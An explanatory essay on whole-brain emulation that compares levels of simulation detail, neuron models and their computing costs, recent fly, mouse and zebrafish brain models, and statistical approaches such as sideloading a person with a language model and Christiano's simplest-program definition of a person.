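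| Level | Name | What the model tracks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Computational module | Information processing at a high level, as in classic AI |
| 2 | Brain region connectivity | Regions, each with its own function, and the links between them |
| 3 | Analog network population | Average activity of neurons or groups of neurons |
| 4 | Spiking neural network | Individual spikes and the changing state of synapses |
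| 5 | Electrophysiology | Ion channels, currents and voltages in the parts of each neuron |
| 6 | Metabolome | Concentrations of transmitters and metabolites in those parts |
| 7 | Proteome | Concentrations of proteins, and how active each gene is |
| 8 | States of protein complexes | How proteins have joined together |
| 9 | Distribution of complexes | Where in the cell those complexes are |
| 10 | Single molecules | The position and random motion of every molecule |
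| 11 | Quantum | Quantum interactions in and between molecules |

The lowest-numbered levels require the most understanding of the brain. To build a level 1 model of memory, builders would have to work out what the brain's memory systems compute and write a program that computes the same thing. At level 10 they could rely on well-understood mechanics, but they would need data on about 10^25 molecules and, by the roadmap's estimate, 10^43 operations per second. Level 11 would matter only if the brain used quantum effects beyond ordinary chemistry. Sandberg and Bostrom rate this very unlikely, because such effects should vanish about ten billion times faster than neurons work.

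An informal poll at the workshop produced a consensus for levels 4 to 6. Two participants were more hopeful about simpler models. Two others thought the first emulations might need elements of levels 8 and 9, though later ones could mostly run at levels 4 and 5 once researchers had learned what to leave out. Fiala thought that capturing what is specific to one brain takes at least level 4, and that capturing the full contribution of ion channels and chemical signals probably takes level 6 or deeper.

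The roadmap names only thirteen participants, several of them philosophers, so the poll is weak evidence. The poll also left a wide range open, because its consensus included both level 4 and level 6. The roadmap estimates that simulating a human brain would take 10^18 operations per second at level 4 and 10^25 at level 6, or ten million times as many.

### What a model neuron computes

Moving from level 3 to level 4 replaces average firing rates with individual spikes. This may matter for two main reasons. People recognize what they see so quickly that their neurons have little time to convey anything through an average rate. Also, whether a synapse strengthens or weakens can depend on which of two neurons fired first, to within 5 milliseconds. Sandberg and Bostrom concede that the evidence is incomplete, but cautiously assume that exact timing matters.

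The simplest common model that produces spikes is the integrate-and-fire neuron. Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, used one version for the whole fly brain. Each neuron has a voltage v and an input g, which change as follows:

dv/dt = (g − (v − V_rest)) / T,  dg/dt = −g / τ

When a neuron fires, the program waits 1.8 milliseconds and then changes g in each neuron it connects to, by an amount proportional to the number of synapses between them. The change is positive if the firing neuron is excitatory and negative if inhibitory, and it fades over about 5 milliseconds (τ). While it lasts, it pushes v away from its resting value of −52 millivolts, and v leaks back over about 20 milliseconds (T). If v reaches −45 millivolts, the program records a spike, resets v to −52 and keeps the neuron from firing again for 2.2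 milliseconds. With these settings, a resting neuron fires only if roughly 160 excitatory synapses act on it at about the same time.

In this model a spike is just an entry in a list. The model that Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley published in 1952 computes the spike itself, by treating the cell's membrane as an electrical circuit:

C dV/dt = I − g_Na m³h (V − E_Na) − g_K n⁴ (V − E_K) − g_L (V − E_L)

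Here C is the membrane's capacity to store charge and I is the incoming current. The other terms are currents of sodium, potassium and a general leak. Each depends on a maximum conductance g and on how far the voltage V is from the value E at which that current would stop. The variables m, h and n run from 0 to 1 and describe how open the channels' gates are. The value each variable moves towards and the speed at which it moves both depend on V.

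A small rise in voltage opens sodium gates, and the sodium that flows in raises the voltage further and opens more of them. Slightly later, other sodium gates close and potassium gates open, which brings the voltage back down. Because the gates produce the spike, nobody has to program a threshold or a reset. A researcher can also block some of the sodium channels, as a local anaesthetic does, and see what happens to the spike, which isn't possible with an integrate-and-fire neuron because it has no channels. This realism requires more arithmetic. In 1952, calculating a single spike on a hand-cranked calculator took eight hours.

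Both models treat the neuron as a single point, but a real neuron is a branching tree, and the voltage at the tip of a branch can differ from the voltage at the cell body. A multi-compartment model divides the tree into pieces small enough that the voltage within each is nearly uniform. At every time step, it solves equations like Hodgkin and Huxley's for each piece, including the current flowing in from neighbouring pieces. The model can therefore represent how a synapse's position changes its effect. For example, an inhibitory synapse can block an excitatory signal that has to pass it on the way to the cell body, but may hardly affect a signal from another branch. The main argument for level 5 is that these interactions allow parts of a single neuron to act as small networks.

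### The cost for a human brain

Sandberg and Bostrom reproduce a 2004 comparison by Eugene Izhikevich of the operations that various models need for each millisecond of simulated time. For 86 billion integrate-and-fire neurons, at 5 operations each:

86 × 10^9 neurons × 5 operations × 1,000 milliseconds = 4.3 × 10^14 operations per second

| Model | Operations per neuron per millisecond | Operations per second for 86 billion neurons |
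|---|---|---|
| Integrate-and-fire | 5 | 4 × 10^14 |
| Izhikevich (2003) | 13 | 10^15 |
| Hodgkin-Huxley | 1,200 | 10^17 |
| Hodgkin-Huxley with 1,000 to 10,000 compartments | 1.2 to 12 million | 10^20 to 10^21 |

Izhikevich's model reproduces 21 of the firing features on his list, compared with 19 for Hodgkin-Huxley, and needs about a ninetieth of the computation. Its two equations imitate the shape of the biological dynamics without representing ion channels, so it suits a builder who needs accurate spikes but doesn't plan to test drugs on the emulation.

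(An appendix to the roadmap gives only 1.2 × 10^18 operations per second for the compartment model. It seems to have treated Izhikevich's count per millisecond as a count per second, and the corrected figure is 1.2 × 10^21.)

None of these figures includes synapses, and a brain has over a thousand times as many synapses as neurons. If each of 10^14 synapses needs computation only when a spike arrives, and neurons fire about once per second, the program has to deliver about 10^14 signals per second, which is comparable to the computation needed for the simplest neurons. But if every synapse has its own changing state, and the program updates that state a thousand times per second, using ten operations each time, the synapses alone need 10^18 operations per second. That is more than everything in the table except the compartment models.

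Zanichelli and colleagues say that for brains of mammalian size the main hardware bottlenecks are now memory capacity and the connections between processors. *CerebroSim* (Feng, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) illustrates both bottlenecks. It simulated 86 billion integrate-and-fire neurons with 100 trillion synapses on 18,432 nodes of LineShine, a supercomputer in Shenzhen. The program sustained 2.4 × 10^16 operations per second, about 1 percent of those nodes' peak speed. The average message between processes was 357 bytes, and a message that small uses about 4 percent of a network link's capacity. The whole-brain simulation also needed the memory of at least 4,608 nodes.

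Feng and colleagues describe a method that saves memory by regenerating a neuron's connections from a random seed each time the neuron fires, instead of storing them. In a test on less than 1 percent of the brain's regions, this and a more compact index cut memory use to 22 percent of the baseline. Izhikevich had used the same method in 2005 to run 10^11 neurons on 27 processors, taking 50 days to simulate one second. The method works only because the connections are random. It is of little use for emulating an individual, because no seed will regenerate the synapses of a particular scanned brain, and any synapse changed by learning has to be stored.

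### The disputed ingredients

After choosing a neuron model, a builder still has to decide what else to simulate. Sandberg and Bostrom informally rated how likely several features are to be necessary, but the question is still unsettled.

Plasticity, the way synapses change with use, is the easiest detail to justify including. An emulated person whose synapses never changed might keep a phone number in mind for a few seconds but would form no lasting memories, and Sandberg and Bostrom expect the result to be "a severely confused mind." Synapses also become temporarily stronger or weaker after repeated use, and a model without this adaptation might mishandle the timing of sounds and movements. Sandberg and Bostrom rate adaptation very likely to be needed, and it would add only one to three variables per synapse. Lasting change is harder to model because it involves about 200 kinds of molecule,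 although many of these may do the same few basic jobs.

Neuromodulators such as dopamine and serotonin change how neurons respond to other signals. Researchers knew of more than 200 in 2008, and Sandberg and Bostrom thought it very likely that an emulation would also need undiscovered ones. Without neuromodulators, a model fitted to recordings of a calm person might keep producing calm behavior during a fire alarm, because nothing in it could shift the whole brain into a different state.

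Some of these chemicals also drift through the fluid between cells and act on neurons that have no synapse with the cell that released them. A connectome doesn't show this process, called volume transmission. Dopamine from a single release can be detected 20 micrometres away, and nitric oxide reaches up to 200 micrometres. This spread might explain why strengthening one synapse makes its neighbours easier to strengthen for about ten minutes. A model without volume transmission could therefore learn slightly different things from the same experience. Sandberg and Bostrom call it "somewhat likely" to be necessary for emulation.

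Gap junctions are channels that join two neurons electrically. If a model omitted them, cells that normally fire together might fall out of sync. The roadmap describes them as relatively rare in mammals, though they occur in the retina and parts of the brainstem. They are awkward to simulate because each cell's voltage continuously affects the other's, so the simulation must do more than send a message when a neuron spikes.

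Glia, the brain's non-neuronal cells, support neurons, but they also produce waves of calcium and can excite or inhibit nearby neurons. The roadmap rates them as only a "possible" requirement. Simulating them in detail would take at least ten times as much storage, but the increase in computation would be more modest because glia change slowly, over seconds. Leaving them out would probably do little harm in a one-second simulation but could matter more over an hour, for instance if they regulate the local energy supply.

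### Why wiring is not enough

Many of these ingredients matter because a wiring diagram specifies so little. It omits the strength of each synapse and can't always show which synapses work. Some are "silent" because they lack a particular receptor, but they look the same as working ones in electron micrographs. Two brains with identical diagrams could therefore behave differently.

The worm *C. elegans* is the best test of whether wiring is enough, because researchers have known its wiring for decades. If it were enough, they should be able to use the wiring diagram to predict how activity spreads when they stimulate a neuron. Shiu and colleagues cite recent measurements in which predictions from the diagram alone were poor, apparently because worm neurons also signal outside their synapses. They add that studies of the worm and of a small network in crustaceans show that wiring constrains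 how a circuit works but doesn't determine it.

But the worm may be an unusually hard case. Randal Koene, who took part in the 2007 workshop, told the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) that the worm's neurons work without spikes and that nearly every one has its own specialized job. He compares them to 302 different brain regions. In a larger brain, where many similar neurons share a task, errors about individual cells might partly cancel out.

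Koene objects more broadly that the 2008 report does not deserve the name "roadmap." He thinks it deals almost entirely with acquiring structure and neglects system identification, the task of working out what an unknown component does from the signals that enter and leave it. Researchers draw a boundary around a piece of brain, decide which signals matter, record them entering and leaving, and fit a function that turns inputs into outputs. Koene's example is Ted Berger's work on a prosthesis for the hippocampus, a region important for memory. Berger's models use Volterra expansions, which add up the effects of single past inputs, then of pairs, then of larger combinations. A pair term can capture, for example, that two spikes close together have more effect than two further apart.

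The objection is a little unfair, because Sandberg and Bostrom did recognize the problem. They call estimating a model's parameters from images the "hardest and currently least understood issue" in interpreting a scan. But they hoped to solve it mainly with better images, and Koene is right that this may not work. He guesses, as "strictly a hunch", that builders will collect most data at one level and more detailed data in some places. They would combine a connectome with a great deal of electrical recording, and study proteins only in representative samples.

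Recording alone can't always show which neurons drive others. If neurons A and B always fire together, A may be driving B, or a third neuron may be driving both. Both models would fit the recording, and their predictions would differ only for what happens when A is silenced. Zanichelli and colleagues therefore want experiments that switch neurons on and off. Such experiments are practical in worms and flies, but nobody can perform them on every neuron of a living person.

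### What the fly model got right

Shiu and colleagues tested how well a brain model can work when it is built from wiring and a little chemistry. All the neurons in their model are identical apart from their connections and their predicted transmitters, which determine whether each neuron excites or inhibits others. Most of the physical constants come from earlier research, and the only free parameter is how strongly a single synapse affects the next neuron. No neuron fires without input. The model has no body, so its output ends at the neurons that would control muscles or carry commands out of the brain.

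Most of the tests concerned MN9, a motor neuron that helps a fly extend its proboscis to feed. When the researchers activated the model's sugar-sensing neurons, MN9 fired in every run. When they shuffled the strengths of the connections, it fired in only one of 100 runs, so the result depends on the fly's particular wiring.

They then compared the model with living flies, using light to activate 106 types of neuron one type at a time. The model predicted that 11 types would make the fly extend its proboscis, and 10 did. It predicted that the other 95 would have no effect, but 4 of them also caused extension. The model was right about 101 of the 106 types, or 95 percent, but predicting "no effect" every time would have scored 87 percent. The more informative result is that the model identified 10 of the 14 types that caused extension, with one false alarm.

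Of the 164 predictions the team could check, 91 percent were right, or 84 percent without the 106-type experiment. Some of the successes were surprising. The model predicted that a group of taste neurons previously associated with attraction to low salt would discourage feeding, but not enough to overcome a strong sugar signal, and experiments confirmed both. It also correctly predicted that only one of two groups of antennal sensory neurons would strongly activate a certain grooming neuron, even though both connect to it directly.

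The model's failures point to specific omissions. In real flies, activating a neuron type called Phantom triggers feeding, probably because it inhibits another inhibitory neuron. The model can't reproduce this because that second neuron is already silent in the simulation, so inhibiting it changes nothing. The model also failed on Usnea, a type that seems to signal with neuropeptides, which the model leaves out along with gap junctions, neuron shape and internal states such as hunger.

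The model is good evidence that level 4 with fixed synapses can trace a short path from a sense organ to a movement. Most of its predictions were about whether a neuron fires or matters at all, and Shiu and colleagues don't expect its firing rates to be accurate. Reproducing rhythm and timing may require more physical detail. According to *A lightweight data-driven spiking neuronal network model of Drosophila olfactory nervous system*, earlier integrate-and-fire models of the fly's sense of smell missed several characteristic firing patterns, including the rhythmic firing that odours evoke.

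### The largest simulations

The largest recent simulations have either great detail or as many neurons as a human brain. In 2025 a Japanese and American team simulated the whole mouse cortex on the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku, with 9 million multi-compartment neurons and 26 billion synapses. *Fugaku supercomputer powers detailed mouse brain simulation* reports that one second of activity took at most 32 seconds to compute. The Allen Institute's *One of world's most detailed virtual brain simulations* shows the cortex at rest. The model has only about 13 percent of a mouse's neurons because it omits everything outside the cortex, including the cerebellum, which coordinates movement, and the hypothalamus, which regulates hunger.

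The run also allows a rough check of the estimates of computing requirements. Feng and colleagues cite an estimated speed of 7.3 × 10^15 operations per second for the run. Each simulated second took 32 seconds, so the run used about 2.6 × 10^10 operations per neuron per simulated second. Simulating 86 billion such neurons in real time would need about 2 × 10^21 operations per second, which is close to the corrected figure for compartment models.

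The 2026 human-scale simulation by Feng and colleagues has about twice as many synapses as the Fudan University run of 2024, which had 47.8 trillion. Like the earlier run, it has no connectome. The team divided the brain into about 20,000 blocks, used MRI to estimate how many neurons each block contains and how strongly the blocks connect, and drew the strengths and delays of individual synapses at random. The synapses never change, because the team judged that there was too little evidence to set plasticity parameters across a whole brain.

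The paper's biological results compare the firing of 5,638 neurons from the part of the cortex that handles touch under "normal" and "epilepsy" settings. The normal version looks steadier, but both versions are simulations, so the comparison doesn't test the model against a real brain. Feng and colleagues also acknowledge an apparent mismatch between the output of spiking simulations and fMRI signals. The run shows that a supercomputer can simulate as many simple neurons as a human brain has, but it tells us little about which level of detail is enough, and a larger computer would not change that.

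### Choosing a level

Sandberg and Bostrom suggest running the same system at several resolutions and comparing the results, with the most detailed model available as a "gold standard." For a small circuit, such as the one that handles smell in the fly, a builder could proceed as follows:

1. Decide which outputs matter and how much error is acceptable. If the purpose is to predict whether a fly approaches an odour, the output is the approach, and the exact rhythm of firing matters only if it changes that. A natural limit on the error is the variation between repeated trials with the same fly.
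2. Build a detailed model, perhaps with compartments and neuromodulators, and a simple one with integrate-and-fire neurons. Fit both to the same recordings.
3. Test both on odours, and on silenced neurons, that played no part in the fitting. If the detailed model fails here, it is not yet fit to serve as a standard.
4. If only the simple model fails, remove one ingredient at a time from the detailed model, refit what remains, and see whether the outputs change by more than the acceptable error.

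It is easy to forget to refit a model after removing a physical detail. A model that has just lost its gap junctions will often behave badly because its other parameters were fitted with them present, even if a refitted model could work without them. It also helps to remove details in pairs, since either one may compensate for the loss of the other. The runs have to last long enough for the missing detail to matter. Turning off plasticity may change nothing in the first second but ruin the model's behaviour by the next day.

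The procedure is much harder to apply to a human brain, because nobody can build the detailed model or collect the recordings needed to check it. Builders would have to rely on results from animals and small samples of human tissue. An ingredient that makes no difference to whether a fly feeds could still matter for human memory, so it would be sensible to repeat the test in a mammal, on a task that involves learning, before leaving it out.

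## Predicting a brain or a person statistically instead

A builder who can't tell which physical details matter could try to avoid the question by fitting a statistical model to recordings of what a brain or a person does. The model need not include ion channels or synapses. It can replace one neuron, the activity of a whole brain, or a person's outward behaviour. In general, the more it replaces, the less the available data constrain it.

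### Replacing one neuron

The easiest thing to imitate is an existing neuron model. In *Single cortical neurons as deep artificial neural networks* (2021), Beniaguev, Segev and London trained artificial networks to reproduce, millisecond by millisecond, how a detailed model of a large cortical neuron responds to incoming spikes. The networks were convolutional in time, meaning they applied the same learned filters to each successive stretch of input. They needed five to eight layers to match the neuron model.

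When the researchers removed NMDA receptors from the model cell, a network with a single hidden layer was enough to predict its response. NMDA receptors pass current only if a transmitter has bound to them and the voltage around them is already raised. Synapses active together on one branch can therefore have more effect than the sum of their separate effects. If the network's depth roughly measures how complicated the cell's response is, most of the complication in this cell comes from these receptors. This can help modelers decide what to leave out of a mechanistic model.

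Because the original was a computer model, the researchers could generate as much training data as they liked, with any pattern of input, which nobody can do with a neuron in a living brain. But the network also inherits any inaccuracies in how the model represents real cells. And a network trained on a cell whose synapses stay fixed contains no rule for changing them, so anyone using it in an emulation would have to add plasticity separately.

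### Forecasting a whole brain

The larval zebrafish is the only vertebrate in which researchers can currently record activity across the whole brain at the level of single cells. *ZAPBench* (Lueckmann, Immer and colleagues, 2025) turns one such recording into a public forecasting test. A six-day-old fish, head held still and tail free, watched moving patterns for about two hours while a microscope imaged its brain every 0.9 seconds. Software extracted the activity of 71,721 neurons from the light of a protein that glows when calcium enters a cell.

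Calcium is only an indirect sign of spikes, and a spike lasts about a millisecond. So even a perfect forecast of these calcium images would fall short of the minimal brain emulation, which has to capture spikes.

The models receive either the last 4 images (about four seconds) or the last 256 (about four minutes) and predict the next 32 (about half a minute). Their score is the mean absolute error, the average gap between predicted and measured activity. Lueckmann and colleagues compare the models with two baselines that need no training. One repeats each neuron's recent average. The other uses the neuron's average response at the same point in earlier repetitions of the stimulus.

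Most models beat both baselines, but not by much at the end of the half-minute forecast. Given four seconds of activity, only 53 of 120 runs beat the stimulus baseline at the last step. With four minutes of activity, the models predicted later steps more accurately, and most did about equally well.

One of these, Time-Mix, predicts each neuron only from that neuron's own past. If half of the fish's brain went silent, Time-Mix would make the same forecast for the other half as before, because it cannot represent one neuron's influence on another. By this measure, it does about as well as models that can. Lueckmann and colleagues suspect that those models make poor use of the information they receive about the rest of the brain.

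The fish saw nine kinds of visual stimulation, and the test keeps one of them out of the training data. On that one, a model that works directly on the three-dimensional video had an advantage only in predicting the next image. Another model, which takes a description of the stimulus as input, did badly because the description was unlike any it had been trained on. Errors also clustered in the pallium, which probably has a role in learning and memory, so they are especially serious for someone who hopes to capture what an individual has learned.

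Mean absolute error also favors cautious forecasts. If a neuron has a 30 percent chance of a burst of activity, the forecast with the smallest expected error is that it will stay quiet. A model could score well without ever predicting the bursts that drive the fish's behavior. Lueckmann and colleagues recommend adding measures of whether the predicted activity looks realistic as a whole.

Later work has tried to make better use of the other neurons. *An AI system to help scientists write expert-level empirical software* (2025) describes a program, written by an AI system, that uses activity across the whole brain to learn a correction to the forecasts. The paper calls this modelling a "functional connectome", which is a reasonable substitute until the fish's actual wiring diagram is ready. But a model fitted only to recordings can't show for certain which neurons drive which.

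*A Sensing Whole Brain Zebrafish Foundation Model for Neuron Dynamics and Behavior* (2025) reports average errors below 0.02 in predicting each neuron's probability of spiking at the next step. This figure is hard to judge by itself, because if most neurons are silent most of the time, always predicting silence would also give a small error. The more interesting result is that the model's activity neither died out nor grew uncontrollably when it had to continue from its own predictions. An emulation must do at least that, though activity can look normal and still be wrong.

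Much less data is available for larger brains. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, researchers can now record about a million cortical neurons in a mouse, under 2 percent of the neurons in its brain.

### Accuracy without the mechanism

In *Discovering Mechanistic Models of Neural Activity*, Lueckmann, Jain and Januszewski (2026) used a simulated fish because nobody knows the mechanism in a real fish well enough to check whether a forecasting model has found it. The simulated fish's circuit includes 36 units that convert the motion it sees into decisions to swim or turn, and the researchers know every connection. They recorded these units under four patterns of motion and held one pattern back for testing. A language model then wrote forecasting programs, while a search procedure repeatedly picked promising ones to improve.

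The best program's error on new recordings of the three familiar patterns was almost ten times smaller than that of standard forecasting methods, but its accuracy dropped sharply on the fourth pattern.

The researchers found the reason by measuring how each unit in the model affected the others. In the true circuit, a layer of 24 units takes its input from an earlier layer of 8, and the 24 do not influence one another. The model made little use of the earlier layer and predicted the 24 from their own recent activity. This works for familiar patterns, presumably because activity changes little from one millisecond to the next and the same units tend to be active together, but these regularities break down when the pattern is new.

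The researchers then repeated the search, this time supplying the arrangement of the layers and which connections exist, but not how strong the connections are or whether they excite or inhibit. The best program from this search stayed far more accurate on the fourth pattern than the unconstrained program. It also recovered which connections excite, which inhibit, and roughly how strong each is. Its error in the effective connections was less than a thirtieth of the unconstrained program's.

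This clear counterexample is convincing evidence that a model can be accurate under familiar conditions without having the right mechanism. It is weaker evidence that a wiring diagram and a recording will together supply everything else, because the simulated fish had only 36 units, all recorded, and hardly any noise. The worm's neurons also signal outside their synapses, so its wiring diagram would be an incomplete hint. The real test will come when specialists finish proofreading the wiring diagram of the ZAPBench fish.

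If the result does carry over, builders could use recordings of a brain to infer the connection strengths that electron microscopy of the same brain doesn't show, which would ease one of the main problems with scanning. For a human, this would require recording individual neurons while the person was alive. Zanichelli and colleagues expect the coverage of such recordings to remain limited in larger brains, even where mapping the wiring becomes feasible.

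In another experiment, Lueckmann and colleagues cut off the true circuit's visual input and scored its forecast like any other model's. It did worse than a flat line because its activity faded without input, whereas in the recording the moving pattern had sustained the activity. A test that doesn't give models the animal's sensory input can therefore rank the correct mechanism below a forecast with no mechanism at all. The researchers recommend giving models the activity of the sensory neurons and judging them mainly on new stimuli or deliberate disturbances.

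### Imitating a particular person

Predicting outward behaviour alone doesn't require recording neurons. "Sideloading" is an informal name for building a model of a person, usually with a language model, from records such as messages, diaries and interviews. In *How Complex Are Individual Differences?*, the pseudonymous essayist Gwern calls a similar idea "beta uploading". As an early example, Gwern describes reacting with horror and then laughter when GPT-2, a language model that is tiny by current standards, imitated the essayist after training on years of chat logs.

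Imitating style is the easy part. Predicting a person's characteristics is harder, even when the characteristic is a single number. Gwern cites a 2018 study by Cutler and Kulis in which a small sample of Facebook posts predicted 13 percent of the variance in measured IQ, and 9 to 17 percent of the variance in five standard personality traits. The baseline here is to guess the average for everybody, which predicts none of it. Because variance is a squared quantity, the typical error shrinks by less than these figures suggest:

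√(1 − 0.13) ≈ 0.93

Compared with guessing the average, using the posts thus reduced the typical error by only 7 percent for IQ and 5 to 9 percent for personality. More text would presumably help, but part of the remaining error comes from the tests themselves, since people don't score the same every time.

Gwern also cites, as a sign that people are predictable, a finding that much of the information in a person's tweets can be extracted from the tweets of the accounts they interact with. But this also means a convincing imitation may owe a lot to what the person shares with their friends. A fair test of a sideload would therefore include a model of the person's closest friend, built in the same way. If the family finds the friend's model nearly as convincing an imitation of the person, then the records contain more about the social circle than about what distinguishes the person within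 it.

### What records leave out

Zanichelli and colleagues' diary example, in which a language model invents an unrecorded childhood event, is an argument about quantities of information. The mismatch between diary and brain is very large if one counts the brain's whole state. Sandberg and Bostrom estimated that storing a human brain as a spiking network would take 8,000 terabytes. Gwern compares this with the most that anyone could write. A person who typed 100 words a minute during every waking moment of their life would produce about 2.8 billion words:

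2.8 × 10^9 words × 8 bytes ≈ 22 gigabytes

The brain's description is about 360,000 times as long as the records. If a brain's state takes N bits to describe and the records contain K bits, there are 2^N possible states and at most 2^K possible sets of records, so the average set is compatible with at least 2^(N−K) states.

Gwern replies that most of those states don't differ in ways that matter. Human brains grow from nearly identical genomes, learn about the same world and do similar things. Given a model of an average brain, the description of a particular person would only need to list the differences, which might be small. In a 1986 study based on how quickly people take in and forget material, Thomas Landauer estimated that a person learns and retains around a billion bits, or 125 megabytes. Gwern allows up to 10 gigabytes for a lifetime's writings, even compressed. On these figures,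 a prolific writer could leave behind more information than they ever held in memory at one time.

The reply weakens the argument from quantity, but it helps much less with the childhood memory, because the records have to contain the right information as well as enough of it. An average brain can supply how people generally feel about their grandmothers, but not what this grandmother said in the kitchen in 1974. If the diary doesn't record that either, adding other text won't supply it.

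Gwern also replies that if someone can't easily recollect a childhood memory, it can hardly be crucial to who they are. If a forgotten event did shape them, one can observe its effect, such as an inability to form romantic relationships, without recovering the event itself. But this reply only deals with forgotten events. The writer in the diary example remembers the event and never wrote it down, and people leave many important things out of their diaries, sometimes because those things are important.

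Causes also can't always be inferred from their effects. Someone may avoid relationships because of abuse, grief or a preference for living alone, and their records might look much the same in each case. The differences would appear only when they met someone they liked or began therapy.

### What richer data could add

The gap might narrow if the records included brain data. In *Modular Brain AUNNs for Uploads*, Gwern proposes training one large neural network on data from many brains and then specializing it to one person. Existing data are scattered, with one mouse supplying a recording of single neurons, another an EEG (electrical activity measured from the scalp), and a third a few slices of connectome. The network would take as input which individual and brain region to reproduce, so it could use what it learned from one brain to fill in another.

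The modules for different regions would pass signals to one another. Each would learn to reproduce the detailed data for its own region, where any existed, and together they would learn to reproduce whole-brain measurements such as the EEG, and even the subject's personality scores. For a new person, the builders would start with cheap overall measurements, then spend the rest of the budget scanning the regions where the model's predictions were least certain. As the general model improved, each new person would need less scanning.

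Nobody has built this, and Gwern admits to "furiously handwaving" over how the whole-brain measurements would train the modules. The proposal also leaves out two-way connections between regions at first, though real brains have many of them. More importantly, matching an EEG doesn't determine the connections that produced it. A scanner that divided the brain into 100,000 blocks and recorded one byte from each every two seconds would produce 180 megabytes in an hour, about ninety times Gwern's upper estimate for a diary kept ten minutes a day for sixty years. But each measurement would average over about 860,000 neurons, so even with this much data we would learn little about any single synapse.

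Zebrafish are a practical way to test the approach. Researchers could train a model on many fish, give it a short recording of a new one, and have it predict how that fish responds to an unfamiliar stimulus or to the silencing of some neurons. The prediction should fit that fish better than it fits the fish's siblings. Researchers could also check Gwern's claim that less and less scanning will be needed by plotting the amount required for a given accuracy against the number of brains already in the model. If the curve levels off well above zero, that level is the amount of scanning each new individual will still need.

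One could test a model of a person by asking it about things that relatives know but the records omit, and counting its right answers, wrong answers and admissions of ignorance. The gap is narrowing if adding brain recordings increases the number of right answers, but not if it only makes the wrong answers sound more like the person.

A distilled emulation avoids the shortage of records. It is a network trained to copy a running mechanistic emulation, much as Beniaguev and colleagues' networks copied a model neuron. The builders can put the mechanistic emulation in any situation and record both its answers and its internal activity as training data. The distilled version could need less computing power, but somebody has to scan the brain and build the mechanistic emulation first. Copying its reactions over the next few seconds is probably feasible. To copy how its beliefs change over ten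 years, the builders might have to run the original for many simulated years. That would take a lot of computing power, and the builders would have to justify doing it if the emulation has experiences.

### The simplest program that fits

When many models fit the same records, an obvious rule for choosing among them is to prefer the simplest. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, wanted to use this rule to define a person mathematically. He was looking for a goal that one could safely give to a powerful AI (Christiano 2012, *A formalization of indirect normativity*). The goal would refer to what a particular human would decide after thinking in favourable conditions, so he needed a definition of that human that didn't depend on understanding brains. He considered the result the first precise goal that was "not terrible," but not an adequate solution.

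A reply in the forum thread *What is paul-boxing?*, evidently by Christiano, describes the definition. One puts a person in a box, records what goes in and what comes out, and takes the simplest model consistent with the record. "Simplest" here refers to the length of a computer program. In one standard version, every program that reproduces the record gets a weight of

2^(−length in bits)

so that a program ten bits shorter counts about a thousand times as much. One then gives the programs a new input and averages their outputs by weight. Nobody could carry out this search, because there are infinitely many programs and some never finish. It is a definition for an AI to reason about.

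One objection is that minds are fragile, so a slightly wrong model would be useless. Christiano replies that fragility makes the task easier, because if small errors lead to bad predictions, a modest number of observations will rule out the wrong models. This is a good argument about errors that affect everything, such as a wrong rule for how synapses change, but it doesn't help with a single missing memory. A model that lacks the memory of one afternoon with a grandmother behaves correctly in nearly every situation, so the record of the person's behavior may never expose the mistake.

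The simplest program may also be a model of the universe rather than of the person. According to a machine-written abstract of Christiano's *Hazards for formal specifications* (2011), if the universe has a short description, that description could be the best specification of someone's behaviour, but it would teach us nothing about the person alone. Such a program could ignore its input and still match the record, because it recomputes what actually happened. Given a question that nobody asked in reality, it might answer with whatever the person did next.

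The other hazards in the abstract involve interference. A more powerful agent that simulated the experiment or controlled the person's surroundings could determine the output without the person noticing. A person who knew that others were trying to model them could also deliberately shape the output. The first hazard sounds remote, but the second applies to any sideload. Someone who knows that their diary will train a model can write it with that in mind, and will probably make themselves seem kinder and more consistent than they are.

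Christiano now regards the definition as mostly superseded, but it remains a useful warning that fitting a simple enough model to enough data may not recover the mechanism. Even a perfect predictor of someone's choices would not tell us what the person wants, because different combinations of desires and mistakes can lead to the same choices, and the simplest combination may not be the true one. Restricting the allowed programs could remove some of the hazards. The wiring diagram was such a restriction in the simulated fish.

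### Combining mechanism and prediction

A hybrid model simulates the mechanism of some parts of the brain and predicts the rest. The builder can hold the wiring fixed and learn the connection strengths, as in the simulated fish, or simulate the network mechanistically but replace each neuron with a learned network. In Gwern's modular proposal, learned modules would fill in the unknown regions and connect the known ones, and builders would replace the modules with biological simulations as those simulations became good enough.

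Predicting a part statistically makes sense if researchers can list its inputs and outputs, sample them widely, and expect it to hold little that is specific to one person. The retina and the response of blood sugar to a meal are reasonable candidates, but the synapses that store a person's memories are not, because a model trained on other people would lack those memories. Simulating the mechanism is also safer when the emulation has to respond to something absent from the recordings, such as a new drug, because a predictor fitted to people who hadn't taken the drug contains no receptor for it to block.

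Errors can build up as signals pass between the parts of a hybrid emulation. A learned module trains on signals from real neighbours, but in the finished hybrid it receives slightly wrong signals from computed ones. It then passes a less accurate signal to the next module. One remedy is to feed a model its own output during training. Lueckmann and colleagues trained their programs on runs of 32 steps, in which each prediction became the input for the next. This was enough to select programs that worked for 256 steps, though at a millisecond per step that is only about a quarter of a second.

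### How these models go wrong

A predictor that lacks a piece of information can give the typical answer, make up a specific one, or indicate that the information is missing. The last is usually best, but a model trained to produce likely text or likely activity won't do it unless its builders design it to.

Giving the typical answer pulls the person towards the average. Statisticians do this deliberately, because it reduces error. If people vary around an average with variance V, and each observation of a person has noise with variance E, the best estimate from n observations is

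average + w × (observed mean − average), where w = V / (V + E/n)

Suppose people tip 20 percent on average, V and E are equal, and the records contain one bill on which a woman tipped 30 percent. Then w is one half and the forecast is 25 percent. With nine such bills, the forecast rises to 29 percent. But the records may hold nothing on whether she would report a friend to the police, in which case the model can only return the average. The resulting person matches the original in small habits but is close to average in the decisions that matter most. Builders can check for this by measuring the model's errors specifically on matters where the original was unusual.

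A model will seem less bland if it picks one plausible answer at random instead of giving the average one. It will then produce definite views and vivid memories, some of them false. Fabricated memories are harder to notice than blandness because they make the imitation more lifelike. Asking the same question in several fresh runs can expose them, since an invented childhood holiday may be in Spain the first time and Denmark the next. Consistent answers don't prove that a memory is real, because a model can make the same plausible guess every time.

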